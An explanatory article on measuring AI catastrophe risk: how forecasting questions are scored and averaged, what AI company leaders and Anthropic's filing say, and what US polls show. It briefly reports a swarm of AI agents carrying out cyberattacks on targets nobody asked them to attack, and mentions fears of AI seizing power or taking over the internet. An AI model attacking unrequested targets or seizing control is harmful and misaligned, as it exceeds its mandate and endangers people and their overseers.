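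In LEAP's case, suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. She expects that whichever scenario comes closest to the truth will get 80% of the votes, and that the other two will get 10% each. The share she should expect for "rapid" is

(0.2 × 80%) + (0.8 × 10%) = 24%

LEAP scores this question by squared error, so the forecaster's best answer is 24%. If LEAP scored by the absolute difference between forecast and result, her best answer would be 10%, the share she thinks most likely. Both answers differ from her 20% probability.

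The same arithmetic can convert an average answer back into a probability. If every panellist expected votes to split 80–10–10, an average answer of 23% would imply a probability of about 19%. If they expected a less reliable panel that split 60–20–20, it would imply only 7.5%. LEAP did not ask panellists how reliable they thought the panel would be, so nobody can make the conversion with confidence. The rough estimate of 4% to 8% for an AI-related catastrophe by 2100, which used these shares as weights, becomes about 3% to 8% under the 60–20–20 assumption. The error affects this estimate less because most of the range comes from not knowing the risk under moderate progress.

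It is also unclear how the panellists understood the question. The full wording, including descriptions of the three scenarios, ran to three and a half pages, and one superforecaster later admitted that he had given his own probability instead of a predicted vote share. If many others did the same, the 23% is a mix of the two.

Two critics pressed the point, and by early December 2025 the Institute had corrected the report. It now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Murphy and Karger still defended the design, arguing that people may disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes, so the Institute can pay for accurate forecasts of them. Karger added that the wording separates a stubborn panellist's own opinion from what he expects his peers to conclude. He also argued that each of the report's five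 main findings was supported by several pieces of evidence, and that the criticism did not affect the results much.

These are good reasons to include the question, but not to leave out the plain one. One of the critics proposed asking both, so that readers would learn what the experts believe and the Institute would still have answers it could score.

Another complaint was that the options started too high. Even in the slow scenario, AI can handle roughly half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person about eight hours, and respondents could not choose anything slower. The Institute replied that the wording "best matching" lets "slow" include even slower futures, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Two people who chose "slow" could therefore have expected quite different technology.

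### One set of answers, four summaries

Even when everyone understands the question, the headline depends on how the researcher combines the answers. Suppose nine experts give these probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2100:

0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 50%

The median is the fifth answer, 5%. Four of the nine gave at least 10%, which is 44%. The mean is the sum divided by nine:

(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*₉) / 9 = 103.1% / 9 ≈ 11.5%

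Forecasting researchers often use another average, the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, *o* = *p* / (1 − *p*), so a 20% chance has odds of 0.25. To average the odds, one multiplies all nine together, takes the ninth root, and turns the result back into a probability:

*G* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*₉)^(1/9) ≈ 0.049

*G* / (1 + *G*) ≈ 4.7%

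Changing one answer at a time shows what each summary responds to.

| Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original nine | 5% | 11.5% | 4.7% | 44% |
| The lowest falls from 0.1% to 0.0001% | 5% | 11.4% | 2.2% | 44% |
| The highest rises from 50% to 99% | 5% | 16.9% | 7.6% | 44% |
| One 10% becomes 9% | 5% | 11.3% | 4.7% | 33% |

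The median describes a typical respondent. A few extreme answers barely change it, so it doesn't show how worried the most worried respondents are.

The mean is more useful for deciding how much to spend on prevention. If a government thinks each of the nine experts is equally likely to be right, its own probability should be the mean, and the expected loss is that probability multiplied by the size of the disaster. The drawback is that high answers dominate the mean, so one respondent who is certain of catastrophe raises it more than several careful sceptics can lower it.

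The geometric mean of odds treats a move from 0.1% to 1% as about as important as a move from 1% to 10%, which suits a subject where people disagree by factors of thousands. It also gives consistent results whether the question is about extinction or survival. But a single answer of zero makes the average zero. Several superforecasters in the XPT answered zero for AI extinction by 2100, and among the rest, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. Anyone using this average has to replace the zeros with some small number, and the result depends on the number they choose.

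The share of experts giving at least 10% addresses the political question of how many take the danger seriously. This share depends heavily on the threshold the researcher chooses, because people favour round numbers. In the invented example, 67% gave at least 5%.

Some forecasters also "extremize" the average, pushing it away from 50%. They reason that if each person holds different evidence, the group should be more confident than its members. According to *two directions for research on forecasting and decision*, the best predictions in a government-funded tournament were extremized judgments from small teams of superforecasters. One common method raises the odds to a power greater than one. With a power of 1.5, the 4.7% above falls to 1.1%. Researchers can tune that power against past results in a tournament, but there are none for human extinction. For that reason, and because people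 who estimate AI risk have mostly read the same arguments, extremizing would probably produce false confidence here.

Experts can disagree widely even when the margin of error around any of these summaries is narrow. For extinction from any cause by 2100, the upper bound of the 95% interval around the superforecasters' median was only about twice the lower bound. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement found this surprisingly tight. The interval covers uncertainty about where the median lies, and when dozens of forecasters give round numbers near the middle, the data can locate the median quite precisely however far apart the other forecasts are.

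### A checklist for comparing two estimates

Before treating one estimate of AI risk as higher than another, a reader can check whether they match on these points:

1. What has to happen for the event to count?
2. By what date?
3. Does the question name AI as the cause, and does it assume anything about AI progress or safety measures?
4. Is the figure a probability, a share of respondents or a forecast of other people's answers?
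5. Did people type a percentage, fill in 1 in X, choose a range or divide up points? What was the lowest answer they could give, and which examples did they see?
6. Who answered, when, and how many of those invited did not?
7. Is the figure a median, a mean or some other average?

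## What do company leaders say about the risk?

Company leaders usually discuss AI risk in interviews, essays and legal filings, where they don't have to specify an outcome or a date. A widely quoted poll of chief executives was little more precise.

### The Yale poll of June 2023

Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a Yale professor, polled 119 chief executives at that year's Yale CEO Summit, an invitation-only online event. They included the heads of Walmart, Coca-Cola, Xerox and Zoom. CNN's Matt Egan reported that 42% of them said AI has the potential to destroy humanity in five to ten years. Fortune (2023) reported how that 42% divided between five years and ten.

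| Could AI destroy humanity? | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, within ten years | 34% | 40 |
| Yes, in as little as five years | 8% | 10 |
| Never, "not worried" | 58% | 69 |

If these were the only options, an executive who expected danger in 2050 had to choose between a date she thought too early and "never".

The bigger problem is that "could" covers very different probabilities. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 can truthfully say that AI could destroy humanity, and so can someone who puts it at 50%. Assuming the other respondents meant zero, the average probability was 0.4% if the 50 executives behind the headline all meant 1%, and 21% if they all meant 50%. Some of the press also dropped the word "could". The Express Tribune's *42 CEOs think AI might destroy humanity this decade* (2023) opened with the claim that a large number of chief executives believe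 AI "will" destroy humanity.

The same article reports that 42% of the executives thought the risk was overblown, while 58% said the disaster could never happen. If everyone answered both questions, at least 16% ruled out the end of humanity but did not call the risk overblown. Perhaps they had a lesser danger in mind when asked whether the risk was overblown, or answered quickly.

The Yale summit poll is best read as a record of the mood among some business leaders a few months after GPT-4 came out. Executives who accept an invitation to a summit are not a random sample, and even a random sample of 119 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. Running a supermarket chain or a drinks company also doesn't give anyone special knowledge of whether AI could kill everyone.

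### What the builders of AI mean by their numbers

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given the best-known estimate of any AI company leader. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports it as a 10% to 25% probability that AI destroys humanity. When Amodei gave that range on a podcast in 2023, he was describing something broader than extinction, a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation, whether caused by an AI system itself, by people misusing one, or by a conflict that AI set off. In September 2025 he told an Axios event that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which also need not mean extinction.

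Other leaders have been vaguer or have refused to give a number. Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, puts the p(doom) of xAI founder Elon Musk at 10% to 20%, without a date. Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said in a 2025 interview that he has no number because giving one would imply a precision that doesn't exist, though he thought the risk was above zero and probably not negligible.

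Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expressed a similar view in September 2026. He said he did not know how anyone could arrive at a 10% chance of extinction, but he called a risk of that size by the end of the decade "unacceptable" (Reuters, *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'*, 2026). A few weeks later, he said the world should tolerate some bad uses of AI, but not "catastrophic risks" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*, 2026).

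Altman was answering questions that Anthropic's staff had raised. That week Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Hubinger put the risk that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that the risk from current models is low, and that he was worried about superintelligence emerging once AI systems build their own successors.

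| Who, and when | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2023 | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, no date | 10–25% |
| Amodei, September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly", no date | 25% |
| Musk, as reported in September 2026 | "Doom", no date | 10–20% |
| Altman, September 2026 | Human extinction by the end of the decade | Gave none |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans within ten years | More than 10% |

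The numbers in the table look similar, and all are far from both LeCun's 0.01% and Yampolskiy's 99.9%. Hubinger's is by far the most alarming because it is for the worst outcome and is the only one with a deadline. Spread evenly over ten years, it comes to at least 1% a year. The AI experts' median forecasts in the XPT implied about 0.05% a year between 2030 and 2050, a twentieth of that.

Amodei's essays show that one leader can have many different outcomes in mind. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, he called the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling. Semafor summarised the disasters he did consider plausible as AI seizing power, autocracies using it for repression, and individuals making biological weapons.

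By September, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would pass the $100 billion threshold in both LEAP and the Delphi study, possibly without killing anyone. Amodei gave no probability for this scenario, and it has little bearing on extinction except that he expected the potential damage to keep growing.

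In November, Amodei (2026) questioned the idea of a fixed number. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejects the picture of developers rolling "grim cosmic dice" and argues that the right choices can make the risks very small. On this view, a single p(doom) hides how much the risk depends on those choices. Someone who expects a 2% risk from a careful industry and a 40% risk from a careless one, and thinks the two equally likely, has a p(doom) of 21%, which matches neither estimate.

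### Two statements without a number

The most influential statement these leaders have made about extinction is a single sentence published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." It gives no probability. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, as did Hinton, Bengio and several hundred other researchers and executives. Politicians have quoted it often.

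The sentence doesn't specify a date, a mechanism or a policy. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign it as honestly as someone who puts it at 50%, since even a 1% chance of extinction would justify making prevention a priority. This is probably why so many people could agree on it. The signatures show that the heads of three leading AI companies were willing to call extinction a serious risk in public, but not how likely they thought it was.

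The Future of Life Institute published a more demanding statement in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The preamble lists human extinction among the concerns, again without a probability. Hinton and Bengio signed this statement too, but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not. Other signatories include the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon, and more than 100,000 people have since added their names.

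Executives can believe AI is dangerous and still oppose a ban, so self-interest is not the only possible reason they signed the statement about the risk but not the one calling for a ban on their work. Amodei, for example, argues in his November essay that a halt is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

### What Anthropic told its investors

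American companies must describe the risks to investors before they first sell shares to the public, and Anthropic published its filing, an S-1, on 26 October 2026. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that the filing discusses concerns that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards and oversight "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse them, weaponise them or let them run with high autonomy. Nolan adds that the filing acknowledges this concern "within our organization". The filing also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Neither Ortutay nor Nolan quotes a probability from the filing.

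Ortutay counts 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts them at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. But length is a poor measure of danger, because the quantum-computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words. Anthropic's pages also cover ordinary business risks, such as losing key staff, running short of computing power or depending on a few large customers. The filing discusses an AI catastrophe partly as a threat to the business, through public backlash and new regulation. Investors can sue a company that conceals a serious risk, so company lawyers have good reason to list remote risks too.

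Mills calls these the wildest risk factors in the history of such filings. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot". Both descriptions seem fair, because the wording is extreme compared with what other companies tell investors but mild compared with a senior employee's public estimate of a more than 10% chance that everyone dies.

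### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Critics have two theories about why an AI company would advertise the dangers of AI. The first is hype, since a technology that could end the world must be very powerful, and that attracts investors. Ortutay comes close to this view when she writes that AI's enormous risk, combined with its potential, is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. The second is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules in their own favor.

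*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes the second argument in detail. Amodei's September essay proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress in democratic countries, and coordination with China. Karpf argues that all of this benefits Anthropic, which already does the testing it wants the government to require of others and was winning the race it proposed to slow. He doubts that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would stay independent without government enforcement. He believes Amodei means what he writes, but thinks his concern comes second to his commercial ambitions, because Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public".

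Warnings can also hurt the companies that issue them, by inviting regulation, frightening customers and helping anyone who later sues. Altman told Fortune that going public in 2026 would be "ill-advised" given the safety concerns, and Shontell reports that Altman would have no problem disappointing investors if he had to stop development. But he also said that OpenAI felt no pressure to go public, which makes the delay weaker evidence of his concern about safety. Anthropic made a more tangible sacrifice when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. The dispute shows that Anthropic will accept losses for some of its principles, though it was not about extinction.

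Much of what the companies do would make sense whether their leaders are worried or cynical. Umoh points out in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that Amodei's limits depend on the whole industry, not on Anthropic acting alone. A cynical company would ask for joint limits because they would restrict its rivals too, while a worried one would ask for them because slowing down alone might only let a less careful company take the lead. Continuing to build AI doesn't prove that a leader is insincere either. He might think the risk is 20% if his company stays out and 15% if it takes part and sets a good example. He should then take part, even though he believes there is a 15% chance of disaster. Amodei gives roughly this argument for founding Anthropic. But every company can think of itself as the careful one, so three companies could all sincerely reason this way and together make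 things worse, for example if their race pushes the risk up to 25%.

Better evidence would be behaviour that only one of the explanations predicts. A worried company might hold back a finished model while a rival sells an equally good one, or support rules that hurt it more than its competitors. Karpf mentions one candidate, Lina Khan's proposal that the Federal Trade Commission hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. Internal emails and board minutes would also help if a court or legislature obtained them, because a company that was only advertising would have little reason to worry in private. The S-1 is already awkward evidence, because by Mowshowitz's reading Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Six weeks earlier, Amodei had written that the industry must pursue this "very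 carefully, if at all".

Altman and Amodei were writing about AI risk before their companies existed, so they can't have invented the danger to sell those companies' products, as the simplest version of the hype theory holds. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI. Amodei worked on a research paper about AI risks in 2016, years before Anthropic was founded. They may still repeat the warning now because it helps sales. Low estimates can also serve a company's interests, since it can escape regulation by persuading governments there is no danger.

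Company leaders' estimates may be wrong even when sincere, and people's views of the risk affect whether they take the job. Someone who thought disaster 90% likely would probably not agree to run an AI company, and someone who thought it impossible would have no reason to found one devoted to safety. Estimates of 10% to 25% are about what one would expect from the people who remain.

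## How likely does the public think an AI catastrophe is?

Pollsters usually ask people how concerned they are about extinction from AI, how large the risk is, or how likely it seems in words such as "somewhat likely". They rarely ask for a probability. The results vary widely. In 2026, 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction, and 6% counted AI among their top two issues. These figures are compatible, because someone can worry about an event they think has a 1% chance of happening, and can expect a disaster without basing their vote on it.

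### Concern about the end of the human race

The polling company YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". It asked 20,810 adults in April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and another 1,989 that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults that used nearly the same wording. YouGov (2025) compared its results for March and June 2025.

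| When | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

YouGov described the six-point rise from March to June as an increase, and it probably was one, but it barely exceeds the margin of error. The June poll covered 1,112 people and had a margin of about four points. If the March poll was about the same size, the margin on the difference between them is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points. The rise also only returned concern to its November 2023 level. General opinion of AI followed a similar path. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which reports polling done with Bentley University, the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026.

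YouGov had some doubts about its first poll, which asked about a proposed pause in AI development and mentioned fears of profound risks before asking about extinction. So in 2023 it repeated the poll with the questions in a different order and added the option to answer that AI could not end humanity, which 10% chose. The share who were concerned stayed at 46%.

It is less clear what people mean by "concerned". Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation with ties to effective altruism, pointed out that respondents might be reporting how likely they think extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. A commenter on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* considered YouGov reputable but thought this ambiguity probably biased the results.

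Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 adults in April 2023 to separate these meanings. When it asked how much they worried in daily life about the negative effects of AI, 72% answered only a little or not at all. The other 28% worried at least a fair amount about AI harms of any kind, but 46% told YouGov that same month that they were concerned about the end of the human race. Many of that 46% must have meant something milder than worry by "concerned".

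### From 43% to 73%

The highest recent figure comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll the university ran with its schools of computing and business and released on 30 September. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were "that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival". Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. The total, 73%, is 30 points higher than YouGov found in June 2025.

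Part of the gap comes from when the polls were taken. In early September, a series of warnings from inside the AI industry reached the news, and *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported that fears of AI wiping out humanity had surged within a week. Concern had also risen in YouGov's polling by then. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* (YouGov) gives 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. If the country was about halfway between them, the overall figure had risen to roughly 52%. But even the figure for liberals was 12 points below Quinnipiac's overall figure, so timing cannot explain the whole gap unless concern jumped again within weeks.

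The answer options explain a little more of the difference between the polls. In YouGov's November 2023 poll, 11% of respondents chose the option for people who weren't sure. Quinnipiac's telephone interviewers read out only four levels of concern, and 2% of respondents gave no answer. Leaving out the undecided in both polls makes the comparison fairer.

| Step | Share concerned |
|---|---|
| YouGov's question, June 2025 | 43% |
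| The same question, September 2026 (rough estimate) | 52% |
| The same, without the undecided (assuming 11%) | 58% |
| Quinnipiac's question, September 2026, without the undecided | 74% |

On these assumptions, the date accounts for about nine points and the "not sure" option for about six. The remaining 16 or so must come from the wording, the interview method and the choice of respondents, which no poll has varied one at a time.

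The wording probably matters a lot. YouGov asks whether AI *will cause the end* of the human race, whereas Quinnipiac asks whether it *could potentially threaten* survival. A threat to survival may not end in extinction, and "could" covers even remote possibilities, as in the Yale poll of executives. Someone who sees only a small risk may therefore be concerned in Quinnipiac's sense but not in YouGov's. Quinnipiac's question also doesn't specify how AI would threaten survival. In the same poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Some of the 73% may therefore have been thinking of terrorists or governments using AI.

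Many may also have been expressing a general unease about AI. In March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an earlier poll with the same title, asked 1,397 adults how concerned they were about AI, without mentioning survival. Eighty percent were concerned, and 38% were very concerned, the same share that was very concerned about human survival six months later. The two polls surveyed different people, so the match could be a coincidence. Still, it is odd that human survival produced no more strong concern than AI in general. Respondents were not concerned about everything, since 69% of workers in the March poll were not concerned that AI would make their own job obsolete.

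The two pollsters also recruit respondents differently. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, which anyone can join, while Quinnipiac calls random telephone numbers. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five American surveys of AI and excluded all opt-in polls because they can be badly wrong. He cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while Pew Research Center found 3% with a random sample. People who click carelessly can make a rare opinion look common. But if this had inflated YouGov's figure, the true gap between the polls would be even larger than 30 points.

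### How likely, and how large a risk?

Questions about likelihood come closer to the estimates that researchers and forecasters give, though most of them still use words.

| Who asked, and when | Outcome | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | AI causes extinction, no deadline | 44% very or somewhat likely |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | AI causes extinction within 50 years | 22% at least moderately likely |
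| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | AI causes extinction within 10 years | 9% at least moderately likely |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Humanity goes extinct because of AI | 27% likely |

The first three results come from about the same time, so a change in the technology can't explain why they differ. When Rethink Priorities shortened the horizon from 50 years to 10, the share fell from 22% to 9%. The difference between YouGov's 44% and Rethink Priorities' 22% is harder to interpret, because YouGov set no deadline and the two scales used different words. Someone who told YouGov that extinction was "somewhat likely" might have chosen "slightly likely" on Rethink Priorities' scale.

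Rethink Priorities also checked whether people were hiding their real views, perhaps for fear of looking unhinged. It asked them to guess what percentage of other Americans thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13%, a little above the 9% who held that view themselves. Some people may have understated their own belief, or they may just have overestimated how many others held it.

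The Argument, an American online magazine, commissioned the 2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) gives no time frame for the extinction question. The 27% is not evidence of a fall from YouGov's 44% or a rise from the 9%, because no two of these polls used the same question.

From 13 to 15 September 2026, the polling firm Public First ran an online survey for the news site Politico, asking Americans how large the risk was that AI would destroy humanity. The survey took place during the public argument about Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%. Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency, gives the fullest breakdown.

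| Risk that AI destroys humanity | Share |
|---|---|
| Almost certain to happen | 17% |
| Large or moderate | 46% |
| Small | 15% |
| None | 7% |
| No answer | about 15% |

News outlets summarised these answers differently. Sputnik led with the 78% who saw any risk. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) used the 63% who called the risk at least moderate, but described their judgment as fear. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) rounded the same figure up to about two-thirds.

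These figures don't measure how many Americans expect AI to destroy humanity. People call a risk "moderate" partly because of how bad the outcome would be, and many would call a 5% chance of everyone dying moderate or worse. Only the 17% clearly expected the disaster. That is a large minority, but the figure may be unreliable because it comes from an online poll taken in an exceptional week.

The more dependable result is that few Americans rule out extinction. Seven percent saw no risk in Politico's poll, and 10% called it impossible in YouGov's second poll three years earlier, although the pollsters, the wording and the news at the time all differed. Roser restates Quinnipiac's 73%, which measured concern, as the share of Americans who believe there is a risk. That may understate the share who believe it, since people can accept that a risk exists without being concerned about it.

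The probability the public has in mind is much harder to determine, because the median answer from college graduates in the XPT's companion survey fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million when the format changed. Researchers don't seem to have asked the same people for both a verbal rating and a numerical probability, which would show what probability they mean by "likely".

### Why do so few people treat it as a priority?

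In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. Jain adds that 25% of all voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction but did not put it in their top two. The other figures in the table are calculated from these three by subtraction.

| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks extinction likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
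| Does not | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

Among voters who thought extinction likely, about 7% (2 out of 27) made AI a priority, compared with about 5% (4 out of 73) of everyone else. Rounding could shift either figure by a point or two, so there may be almost no difference. People who really expected AI to cause extinction should be far more likely than others to care about AI policy, but these voters were barely more likely to make it a priority.

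A voter can hold both views without contradiction. She may expect extinction to be 200 years away, or believe that no politician can prevent it. She may also be limited to two issues and choose her rent and her medical bills. An issue that ranks third can still matter to her, so the headline on Jain's piece, that these voters "don't care", goes too far.

But these explanations probably don't account for 25 of every 27 people who think extinction likely. Jain thinks voters see worrying possibilities, but that the danger remains theoretical until they notice AI in their own lives. The poll offers some support for this. Voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. Rethink Priorities similarly found in 2023 that people's daily worry about AI was more closely correlated with expecting it to do more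 harm than good than with expecting extinction. It suggested that losing a job is easier to imagine than extinction, and that people feel more able to do something about it.

Extinction also ranks low among people's concerns about AI. In YouGov's June 2025 poll, 16% were very concerned about AI ending the human race, while 63% were very concerned about misleading video and audio deepfakes. AI ranks low among possible causes of extinction too. Only 4% of Rethink Priorities' respondents picked it as the most likely cause, while 42% picked nuclear war. YouGov's second 2023 poll asked how concerned people were about each of nine possible causes, and AI came fifth.

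All this suggests that many people come up with the answer "likely" when a pollster asks, rather than already holding a belief they act on. Rethink Priorities calls such answers pseudo-opinions and warned that its own questions might be collecting some. But the answers it collected were not purely random, since people who expected extinction within 50 years were also more inclined to support a pause in AI research.

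A weakly held opinion can also harden quickly. Jain compares AI with abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights in the United States, was unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court overturned it. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to harden opinion on AI. The 6% figure predates the September warnings and may already be outdated.

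### Liberals and conservatives have moved apart

In 2023, YouGov found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, concern had risen by 19 points among liberals and fallen by one point among conservatives. Other questions also show more concern on the left. In a poll for *The Economist*, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

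Liberals and conservatives lived through the same three years of AI progress. Perhaps liberals took the new evidence more seriously, or perhaps their answers about extinction reflect a growing distrust of AI companies and a government friendly to them. The polls cannot distinguish between these explanations. If the second is right, some of the increase reflects attitudes to the people in charge of AI more than a change in the expected chance of extinction. Conservatives' answers are puzzling for a different reason: the overall figure did not change despite ChatGPT's successors, a run of cyberattacks by AI agents and warnings from company leaders.

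The partisan divide is smaller on general attitudes. In the Pew survey that Roser uses, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI.

### Outside the United States

Most polls that ask directly about extinction are American, and evidence from elsewhere is usually about general attitudes to AI. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported that worry in Britain grew after the September warnings. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* describes a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 opinion studies around the world, and finds Americans and Britons more concerned than optimistic. *What does the public think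 about AI*, a review from the Centre for the Governance of AI, warns against generalising its findings to other parts of the world.

Nervousness about AI is a poor measure of how many people expect a catastrophe. People can be nervous because of their jobs, their privacy or their children's homework, and American data suggest that such everyday harms affect people's feelings about AI most. How negative the answers are also depends heavily on how pollsters ask. Roser found more negative than positive answers in all five of his surveys, but the results varied widely. At one end, Gallup found 39% negative and 9% positive, with 52% choosing a middle answer. At the other, Quinnipiac's March poll offered no middle answer and found 55% negative and 34% positive. In early 2023, Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected more good than harm from AI. About two months later, Rethink Priorities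 found 48%. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can "think for themselves", which may have frightened people. Translation could create differences between countries in the same way.

People who are excited about AI do not necessarily think the danger is low either. In ESPAI, respondents who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates than those who had studied in Europe or North America, the opposite of what the public mood in those regions would suggest. These respondents were researchers, and the public in China or India may well see things differently. But if people in all 32 Ipsos countries had answered YouGov's question about the end of the human race, the differences between countries could look quite different from those Ipsos found in nervousness and excitement.

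## Does the public want international action, and do risk estimates affect that?

People can expect AI to do terrible harm and still not want their government to sign a treaty about it. They may prefer national rules, distrust the other signatories, or think the danger comes from criminals no treaty would reach. Pollsters have often asked Americans about the speed of AI development and about pauses or bans, but rarely about international agreements. Support mostly shrinks as questions get closer to what a treaty would involve.

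### What the 64% means

In September 2026, the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 American adults from a randomly recruited panel, from the 24th to the 28th. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, and 8% thought too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was developing too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans.

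The finding that most Americans think AI is developing too fast doesn't show support for a treaty, because the question was about the pace inside the United States and didn't propose a remedy. A truck driver who fears for his job could answer "too fast" and want only retraining. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) also reports that about eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China. At least roughly a tenth of respondents must therefore have thought both that AI was moving too fast and that competing with China was highly important. They might support a treaty that slowed both countries, but probably not one that slowed only the United States.

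The same caution applies to the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) survey from June and July, in which 68% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. They were judging their own government's rules, which it could tighten without international action.

### Pauses and bans

Poll questions about a pause or a ban name a specific policy. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. The progressive polling firm Data for Progress described the proposal to more than 1,300 likely voters, and Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it. The bill would also direct the United States to seek agreements preventing superintelligence anywhere in the world, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to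 Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office. But Common Dreams describes the poll question as covering the pause and the ban, so the 68% is weak evidence of support for those agreements.

Other polls have found similar majorities. The Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults and found that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent systems. In Britain, YouGov polled 2,344 adults in January 2025 for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. *Time* reported that 60% favoured outlawing AI that is smarter than humans.

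Majority support for a pause dates back to at least April 2023, when Rethink Priorities found that 51% of Americans supported a pause on some AI research and 25% opposed it.

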